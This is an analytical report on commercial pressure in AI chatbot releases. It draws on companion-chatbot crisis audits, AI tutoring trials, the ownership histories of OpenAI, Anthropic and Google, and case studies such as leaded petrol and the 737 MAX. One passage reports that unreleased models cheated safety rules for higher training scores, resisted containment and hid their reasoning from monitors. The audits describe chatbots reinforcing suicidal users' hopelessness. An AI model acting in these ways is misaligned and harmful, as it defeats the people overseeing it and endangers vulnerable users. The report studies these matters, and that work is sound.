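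The simulated users put pressure on the models, and the result depends on which behaviours the researchers chose to include, so it does not mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations are harmful. Another AI model did the scoring, and a majority of expert reviewers agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they checked. Several of the researchers had also worked on OpenAI's study with MIT, so fewer people are doing this work than the number of studies suggests.

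Singapore's media and technology regulator worked with FAR.AI, a research organisation, to compare chatbots that people already use. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations from May to July 2026 between the chatbots and six simulated users in a suicidal crisis. They counted harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as agreeing with a user's hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

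| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Companion apps (Character.AI and Replika) | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 10–23% |

An OpenAI model did the scoring, which could have favoured GPT-5.5, but Claude had fewer harmful instances per conversation. Experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour but not the scores. Even so, the gaps between models are too wide to dismiss as scoring errors. Companies that compete for many of the same users have released products that behave very differently in a crisis, so competition does not force them all to meet the same standard.

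None of these audits measured effects on real people, but experiments can do so without waiting for a crisis. Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that flattering answers made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else and more inclined to depend on the chatbot.

### What happens to learning

Researchers have already run something close to the homework trial. In the autumn of 2023, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than classmates without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A second version, which gave hints that teachers had helped to prepare, improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm.

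Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 gave very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of lessons with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Teachers led the sessions, and stronger pupils gained most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and much like those from the site without it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

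A developer that had run only the first trial would have expected large benefits, but might have cancelled the product if it had run only the last. The settings differed in several ways, including the students' ages, the teaching they would otherwise have had and how closely anyone supervised them, so it is unclear from the three trials which difference mattered. Supervision is a plausible explanation, because a teacher can stop pupils from copying answers. If so, the Sierra Leone result is a poor guide to what happens when a teenager uses a free chatbot alone at home. The unequal gains also matter, because a tutor can raise the average and still leave weaker pupils further behind.

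### Which studies could have come before launch

For each effect, the table lists an early developer study beside an outside one. In some cases, smaller or narrower studies came earlier. In March 2023, for instance, OpenAI staff published a forecast of which jobs language models might affect.

| Effect | Product widely available | Developer study | Outside study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI and MIT, March 2025 | Dai and colleagues, June 2026 |
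| Reinforcing delusions | GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's estimates, October 2025 | Kirgis and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Learning | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google DeepMind in Sierra Leone, June 2026 | Bastani and colleagues, trial in autumn 2023 |
| Work | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anthropic's Economic Index, February 2025 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, April 2023 |

OpenAI could have run the trial with MIT before a launch. It needed about a thousand people, special accounts and a month, and at $100 for each person who finished, the payments came to less than $100,000. The Turkish school trial was similar in size. The audit of delusional conversations needed only a few research assistants to copy and paste. The largest benchmarks could not have been run in 2022, because the AI models they use to play users and score answers were not yet good enough. But people could have played the users in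 a smaller test.

Studying rare crises takes larger samples. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, a trial with 981 participants would include fewer than one of them on average, and finding ten would take about 14,000 people. An A/B test can easily reach that many. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so testing that month's update on one in every thousand would have covered 500,000 people. At the rate OpenAI later estimated, about 350 of them would have shown such signs in a week. The company could have compared them with users of the old version if it had been looking for distress at the time. Phang and colleagues believe people should consent before taking part in experiments on their emotional wellbeing. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to ask for volunteers, which might have left out some of the most vulnerable users.

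Other effects could be studied only once many people were using chatbots. Researchers needed a released product before they could follow three years of Reddit posts about it or learn what hundreds of millions of people would choose to ask it. Employers cut back on hiring only once they have reorganised work around a tool and believe that it will last. A pilot at a single company can measure how much faster its staff work, as the customer-support study did, but not whether graduates across the country will find it harder to get a first job.

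## Whether for-profit status changes what is released

Almost any developer could afford a study like OpenAI's trial with MIT. If the profit motive stops companies from running one before a launch, a developer controlled by a nonprofit should release chatbots more cautiously than one that answers to shareholders. Three companies allow a rough comparison. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit when it released ChatGPT, Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation, and Google belongs to a publicly traded company.

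### OpenAI's route from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk, Altman and OpenAI's other founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. According to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026), they meant it to be free of commercial pressure. In 2017 its software beat professional players of the video game Dota 2, and the founders began to argue about money. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told the jury in Musk v. OpenAI that this victory started the discussion of forming a for-profit company, because "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026), a report from the trial, quotes a 2018 email in which Musk told the other founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

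OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive as much as $1 billion, so the cap left investors with nearly as much interest in growth as ordinary shareholders have. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time.

OpenAI's leaders argue that the cost of computing forced this change. Musk's email is good evidence for their argument because he wrote it years before he sued over the result. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that nonprofit money can pay for big projects, but that AI was then a risky investment. Still, the cost was unavoidable only for an organisation that wanted to keep up with Google, as Musk's email discussed. Ai2 and EleutherAI have remained nonprofits and build smaller models.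 Competition therefore helped cause OpenAI's change of ownership, so it is hard to treat competition and ownership as rival explanations of what the company did next.

Motives other than profit also came up at the trial. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that OpenAI executives worried in 2017 that Musk "could become a dictator", and that he later suggested folding the organisation into Tesla. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance group, told Axios that the motive was power. That motive can be as strong in a nonprofit's leaders as in a company's.

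The nonprofit's board was formally in charge when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the for-profit arm as "always" under the nonprofit's control. But Toner says the directors learned of the launch on Twitter, and Murray and Andhov think the commercial subsidiary had become the real decision-maker. The launch shows that formal nonprofit control did not slow OpenAI down, but it is much weaker evidence of how a nonprofit without investors would have behaved.

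A year later the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees objected, and within five days Altman had returned and a largely new board was taking over. Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests prevailed. That is a fair reading of Microsoft's role, though some employees may simply have thought the directors were wrong. Taylor denies that the dismissal was about product safety or the pace of development, so it is not a clear case of a nonprofit board trying to stop a release. Later directors could still reasonably conclude that overruling a popular chief executive is very difficult.

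In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the Foundation's wealth depends on the company's value, so a delay that hurt the business would also reduce the money available for charity. OpenAI's chair presents this link as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), because it gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources".

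OpenAI's announcement about erotica and Turley's "Code Orange" message came in the same month. The new legal form is unlikely to explain either, because the nonprofit had at least as much formal control after the change as before.

### Anthropic's early restraint

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, and they founded Anthropic a few months later. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that they deliberately gave it a different structure from OpenAI's. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors.

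In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, it finished training a chatbot called Claude. Amodei decided not to release it and had staff continue safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo writes that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" in a later interview quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

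Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is the clearest example of a chatbot developer giving up a lead, but it deserves somewhat less weight than that suggests. The account comes mainly from Amodei, whose company benefits from a reputation for caution. He also could not have known in 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so he may not have realised how much he was giving up. And he delayed the release because he feared it would set off an arms race and leave too little time for safety work, not because he was waiting for a study of Claude's effects on its users.

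Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV. The company's legal form had not changed since the previous summer, but ChatGPT had started the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid, so there was less to gain by waiting. The extra months of testing may also have made Anthropic more confident. Amodei compared his choice with the prisoner's dilemma, the game theory problem that the two firms in the earlier example face when each bears little of the harm.

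### Promises and a stock market listing

Anthropic responded to the dilemma by making promises that rivals might copy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Perrigo that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

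In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Competition puts the most pressure on promises to stop alone, because rivals can use the time to catch up. The change is therefore consistent with Strait's prediction, but equally consistent with an explanation based on competition. It probably made little difference to research on social effects. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic's policies had focused on future catastrophes from the start and paid too little attention to harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

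On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning others of the danger, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the statement is hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint. But some of them, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have led or founded other AI companies. The charges concern power and loss of control, and the statement does not discuss Claude's effects on its users.

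At the listing, Amodei answered such criticism in general terms, promising that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. He added that the money raised, more than $81 billion from the offering alone, made this easier. He has a point, since a company with large reserves can survive a delay that might ruin a start-up.

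The listing also raises the financial cost of a delay for the people who decide on it. Each of the seven co-founders owns shares worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them at least $1 billion on paper. The company's 5,300 employees together own an estimated $232 billion. The trust can now appoint four of the seven directors, but the founders can dissolve it if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over, for example, whether to hold a model back "for a couple of months to do extra tests", founders and employees could combine to neutralise the trust. A homework trial would delay a release by about that long.

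Shareholder pressure is so far only a prediction. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments nine months before it had any public shareholders, though its managers may already have been considering a stock market listing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company is losing allies who helped build it, which could also leave fewer people inside to argue for delaying a release.

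### Google's delay and the launch of Bard

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. More than three years later, Pichai still gave safety and reliability as the reasons for holding back, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

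This caution was commercial, since a good reputation is worth money, and Google may have had another commercial reason to wait. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, arguing that a chatbot that simply answers questions gives people less reason to search and click. A company can therefore delay a chatbot to protect an older product, without having assessed the chatbot's effect on anyone's welfare.

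ChatGPT weakened both reasons. If people were going to get direct answers anyway, Google was better off supplying them. TheWrap also predicted that ChatGPT would draw much of the early criticism and teach people to distrust chatbots, which would make it safer for Google to follow. Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December, and the company announced Bard on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

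Google employees objected to launching Bard, and one wrote in an internal group message seen by 7,000 colleagues that it was "worse than useless: please do not launch". PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, then overruled a risk evaluation by her own team. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* dates the evaluation to March, the month Bard was released to the public. If the report is right, Google had assessed the product and launched it anyway. The employees complained mostly about wrong and dangerous answers, which safety testing covers, and there is no sign that anyone had studied how Bard would affect its users over time.

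### Ownership and competition compared

| Decision | Who controlled the developer | Popular rival chatbot? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Nonprofit | No | Released in stages over nine months |
| LaMDA, to late 2022 | Listed company | No | Kept private |
| Claude, summer 2022 | Public benefit corporation | No | Kept private |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Nonprofit, with a capped-profit arm | No | Released to everyone |
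| Bard, March 2023 | Listed company | Yes | Released |
| Claude, March 2023 | Public benefit corporation | Yes | Released |

Google and Anthropic each went from withholding a chatbot to releasing one within months. Neither changed its legal form in that time, but a rival's chatbot became popular. This is better evidence that competition affects release decisions than any comparison between different companies, because each company's owners, most of its managers and much of its technology stayed the same.

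ChatGPT does not fit the pattern. OpenAI released it when no similar product was popular, although competition could still have played a part, since managers can fear a rival that hasn't launched yet. OpenAI was also the only one of the three developers controlled by a nonprofit, yet it released a chatbot before the start-up with investors and the listed company did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if nonprofit control made developers cautious.

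This evidence does not separate the effect of profit from the effects of other differences. There are only three companies, and they are not independent cases, because each was reacting to the other two and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Google also had a search business to protect, unlike the other two. OpenAI handled GPT-2 more cautiously than ChatGPT and took on investors between the two, but by 2022 it also had experience selling access to its models and believed that early release was safer. A fair test would need many developers with different owners, all deciding about similar products at about the same time. The closest to this is the comparison of release documents, in which nonprofits and companies had the same average score, but most of those nonprofits weren't competing to run a popular chatbot.

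### What companies held back in 2026

For-profit companies sometimes withhold products. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said it was difficult to make these models safe enough to release. Employees were discussing whether to keep the most advanced models inside the company permanently, and whether to train new ones at all.

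The reasons they gave were about security and control. The models were hard to contain in internal tests, got around safety rules when cheating earned a higher score in training, and sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Nobody is reported to have wanted to hold a model back because it might make users lonelier or teach pupils less, and OpenAI did not cancel GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason either.

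A company also gives up less than it might seem by keeping a model private, because it can still use the model to do research and write code, or build specialised products on it for business customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", giving the example of security delays to the training of a recent model. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Employees at both companies still feared that executives would choose profit over safety. They know the companies well, but they were predicting a decision that executives had not yet made.

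Some executives have asked for a slower pace across the whole industry. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that building AI too fast is "reckless", but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. NPR reported that Altman told a conference that autumn that the rivalry was a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing". He had already said that OpenAI was delaying its plans to list its shares. Such statements fit the economists' models of a race, but they would be stronger evidence of restraint if they had come with a costly delay.

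These calls are also about how fast AI becomes more powerful. A slower schedule would give developers more time for a trial lasting a school term, but only those that wanted to would run one.

### Evidence from nursing homes

Health care allows a much larger comparison, because thousands of for-profit and nonprofit providers sell similar services in the same places and researchers have records of their patients' outcomes. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other studies had mixed results or found no significant difference.

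When the researchers combined the figures, nonprofit homes had about 11% more staff or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes. Pressure ulcers, the painful sores that develop when someone lies still for too long, were about 0.6 percentage points less common among their residents. Nonprofit homes also seemed to use physical restraints less and break fewer regulations, but chance could explain both differences. Results varied a great deal between studies, and none of the researchers' hypotheses explained why. A family can learn little about a particular home from these averages.

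No one has randomly assigned owners to nursing homes, and Comondore and colleagues don't expect anyone to. For-profit and nonprofit homes may attract different residents or open in different areas. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* cites three systematic reviews that found worse care in for-profit homes, but Nistotskaya and Dahlstrom (2024) report that researchers have no clear consensus that for-profit ownership in itself makes care worse.

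In *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026) studied records of 205,079 people who entered 2,226 Australian care homes between 2013 and 2018. They tried to account for differences between residents by matching people who were alike in age, illnesses, medicines and earlier hospital visits but lived in homes with different kinds of owner. They then followed them for a year. The table compares for-profit and government homes with nonprofit ones.

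| Compared with nonprofit homes | Cities | Inner regional areas | Remoter areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit: risk of death | 13% higher | 17% higher | No clear difference |
| For-profit: unplanned hospital stays | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Government: risk of death | No clear difference | 20% higher | No clear difference |
| Government: unplanned hospital stays | 18% lower | 32% lower | No clear difference |

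The first row supports the idea that profit matters. The third row complicates it, because government homes also have no shareholders but did worse than nonprofit homes in inner regional areas. Rahja and colleagues suggest that government homes accept frail people whom other homes turn away. The study had no usable measure of how much care each resident needed on arrival, so differences in frailty could also affect the comparison with for-profit homes.

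The government homes' better record on hospital stays may be due more to state rules than to ownership. Four fifths of the government homes in the study were in the state of Victoria, which requires its public homes to employ a minimum number of nurses per resident and to report on falls and pressure injuries. Rahja and colleagues did not include state rules in their analysis, so they could not tell how much of the difference the rules explain.

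### Other care providers, and providers that change owner

American for-profit hospitals could apparently afford more nurses than they employ. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* finds that 71% of nurses in for-profit hospitals considered staffing unsafe, compared with 54% in nonprofit hospitals, although the for-profit hospitals had substantially higher operating margins. Critics accuse AI companies of making the same sort of choice, by spending less on safety than they could.

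Studies of organisations that change hands can be more informative because they compare a provider with its own past, but their results are less consistent. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to sell them at a profit. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and a modest fall in emergency visits after such firms bought American doctors' practices. According to *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, some earlier studies of hospitals and nursing homes found more deaths or complications, while others found improvements.

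*Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* followed 429 American home health agencies that changed owner between 2016 and 2019. Three years later, their official quality ratings had risen by almost half a star. The improvement was in measures the agencies reported themselves, such as whether patients had got better at bathing. Hospital admissions, which come from insurance records, did not change. The new owners may have become better at reporting. But only 60 of the agencies had gone from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit, so the study is mostly about new owners in general.

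### How far the comparison carries

Many nursing home residents cannot judge their care or complain about it, as Comondore and colleagues point out. Similarly, people who enjoy a chatbot's flattery are poor judges of whether it is good for them. Owners who want profit can more easily save money on quality when customers don't notice. The health studies therefore make it plausible that for-profit status affects how developers treat their users, though the effect is probably modest, with a lot of overlap between for-profit and other developers.

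The comparison is weaker for the decision to release a product. A nursing home saves money every day by employing fewer nurses, whereas a developer that skips a trial mainly saves time. A nursing home rarely loses its market by opening a few months late. Nonprofit homes can also cover their expenses with fees and public funding, but a nonprofit would need to raise billions of dollars to build a leading chatbot. These studies also measure the quality of existing services, not whether providers studied new ones before offering them.

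The history of American hospices suggests that the kind of investor may matter more than for-profit status itself. *A Strategic Path Forward for Hospice and Palliative Care* describes the first for-profit hospices, in the 1990s, as mostly family businesses with a reputation for excellent care. Many owners later sold shares to the public, and private equity firms then moved in. Concerns about quality grew over the same period, though the paper describes the causes as complicated. Anthropic was a for-profit company when it held Claude back in 2022, but its founders could accept the loss without answering to public shareholders. Its legal form is the same today, but its shares are now publicly traded, so investors can sell them the day it announces a delay.

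## How other technologies were released under commercial pressure

Companies in other industries also had to choose between further study and an earlier launch. Historians, courts and legislators have since obtained many of these companies' records, so outsiders know more about some of those decisions than about most chatbot releases. The same questions apply to leaded petrol, medicines, the Boeing 737 MAX and social media: what people knew before release, who studied the effects, what evidence of commercial pressure the records contain, how the harm came to light, and what changed afterwards.

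### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors began promoting petrol that contained tetraethyl lead, a compound that stops engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* mentions "Devonshire colic", an illness that Europeans got from lead-contaminated alcoholic drinks in the 17th and 18th centuries. General Motors' researchers knew that mixing alcohol into petrol also reduced knocking, but industry executives claimed that lead had no substitute.

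The first deaths were among workers. In 1924 tetraethyl lead poisoned a group of them at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Five of them died and 80% had convulsions, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Environmental Health News reports that 11 more workers died at similar General Motors and DuPont plants around the same time.

The companies paused production and argued that the problem was refinery safety, since petrol at the pump contained less than one part of the compound in a thousand. Refinery workers' deaths were indeed poor evidence of what would happen to a child who breathed tiny amounts for years, but nobody had studied such exposure for long enough to know its effects. General Motors had paid for the government's first tests, and in May 1925 The World, a New York newspaper, reported critics' claims of improper influence over them.

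The best-known critic of leaded petrol was Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist. In a 1925 letter from the Yale Laboratory of Applied Physiology, he urged the US Surgeon General to appoint a commission as soon as possible, because New York's health council had in effect approved the fuel eight days earlier. In a speech that April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". He said the country had to decide whether to follow scientific advice or let commercial interests "subordinate every other consideration to that of profit".

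After a conference on 20 May 1925, the Surgeon General asked seven experts to assess the health hazard of selling leaded gasoline to the public, if possible by 1 January (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*). They found no good grounds for a ban but wanted the government to continue the research. They had worked for less than eight months, too short a time to detect an effect that takes years to appear.

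The government left most of the later research to the companies. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* attributes much of the lead industry's influence to its role as the main funder of studies on lead and health. The oil and lead industries delayed limits on lead in petrol for 50 years, and by the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year. Rosner and Markowitz's history of the dispute, *A 'Gift of God'?*, concludes that scientists and health officials came under pressure in the 1920s to play down the hazard and protect the growing car and petrochemical industries.

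Independent researchers eventually established the harm, and governments began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. By then it had damaged children's intelligence around the world, and it contributed to millions of premature deaths.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs. Doctors identified the cause within about four years, largely because such defects were otherwise rare.

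The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve thalidomide, which Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, attributes to luck and one official's courage. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. It could then start selling the drug unless the FDA objected within a set time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked thalidomide because she thought the manufacturer had not tested it adequately.

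However, companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigation", with almost no supervision. About 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, including at least 624 pregnant women. Ten American babies were born with deformities as a result. Doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Researchers learned very little from this early release because hardly anyone collected the results systematically.

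By comparing drug companies under different rules, Seidman gives useful evidence that commercial incentives affected what they disclosed. In Latin America, where regulation was lighter, the companies made broader claims for their drugs and gave less information about hazards than in the United States. He concludes that concern for reputation was not enough to keep them honest.

In 1962 Congress strengthened the law by requiring companies to submit a testing plan before giving a new drug to people, obtain patients' consent, and show in well-controlled trials that the drug worked. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, point out that Congress had started its hearings because of concern about the price, advertising and doubtful value of many drugs. The thalidomide disaster helped the law pass, but requiring proof of effectiveness would not have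 kept thalidomide off the market, because it worked as a sedative. The stricter rules on safety and human testing were more relevant to the disaster.

The new rules were expensive to follow. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### The drug lag

Critics of the 1962 law said it had created a "drug lag", in which American patients waited longer than others for useful medicines or never got them. The economist Sam Peltzman published the most influential estimate of the law's effect in 1973. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), a defence of that work, he calculated that the law had reduced new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

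A fall in the number of new drugs would be welcome if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman tried to find out how much money patients had been wasting on useless drugs. If exaggerated advertising had led doctors to prescribe such drugs, demand for them should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. He found little difference between demand for new drugs soon after launch and demand four years later, which suggested little waste.

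| Effect of the 1962 law | Peltzman's estimate for each year |
|---|---|
| Less money spent on ineffective drugs | Gain of $100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less competition, and so higher prices | Loss of $50 million |
| Total | Loss of $250–350 million |

Peltzman compared the total to a tax of 5–10% on prescriptions. He was less certain about safety, and thought that the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor delayed any extraordinary advance. He still suggested that society would probably gain by accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide in return for faster breakthroughs.

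The pharmacologist William Wardell provided more direct evidence of delay by comparing the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He found that Britain had gained useful medicines sooner, with little added harm from side effects. For example, British doctors could prescribe two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, to some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take the alternative available in the United States. But practolol later turned out to cause severe eye damage in some patients.

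The FDA told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important ones had hardly changed. It also said that Americans were not missing any valuable drug that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman calls this last claim close to a tautology, because the FDA itself decided which drugs met that description. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau partly retracted the statement, acknowledging that some drugs sold only abroad might be improvements and that high standards inevitably caused some delay. He still opposed repealing the law.

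Danzon and Keuffel note that Peltzman may have overstated the law's costs by blaming it for the whole decline in new drugs. They describe a later study that compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the decline would therefore probably have happened without the law, but it still seems to have roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug.

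The lag later disappeared, and since the 1990s the United States has often received major new drugs before Europe. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers, and the median review of a high-priority drug fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. Danzon and Keuffel cite an estimate that quicker approval led to more serious side effects, which offset only about a tenth of the gain in years of life. Some of the delay had therefore come from slow reviews rather than trials, and the FDA could shorten it while still requiring trials.

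### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote it. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules.

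The new plane had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could activate it.

Boeing had evidence that MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, could be dangerous before the plane first flew. In a 2012 simulator test, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to report the test to the FAA and didn't report it.

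The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. Four of these delegates knew about the simulator test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an older system. They warned in the minutes that if they called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the delegates agreed to the plan. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegates who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

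Other records show pressure at Boeing to save money and time. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to reduce costs. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at a Boeing factory, told the factory's general manager that the military would halt production over safety problems like the ones he was seeing. According to Pierson, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

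In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a change that let MCAS move the plane's tail surfaces further at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The aircraft entered service in May 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Faulty sensor readings had activated MCAS both times. Regulators grounded the plane within days of the second crash, and in December 2020 Congress tightened supervision of the delegated work.

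The crashes also cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). In the two-firm example, a company that pays for most of the harm it causes has good reason to assess its product, but Boeing's managers had not expected the crashes. Liability encourages caution only if decision-makers believe the harm might happen, and schedule pressure makes bad news easier to dismiss.

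### Social media

Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 and over in 2006, and Instagram launched in 2010. No one has produced a study done before either date that examined how the service would affect teenagers.

Facebook did such research later but kept much of it private. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls who had felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram made the feeling worse. Facebook replied that this kind of research could not establish cause and effect, and that for most of the other problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both points were reasonable, but the public could not weigh them until Haugen leaked the documents.

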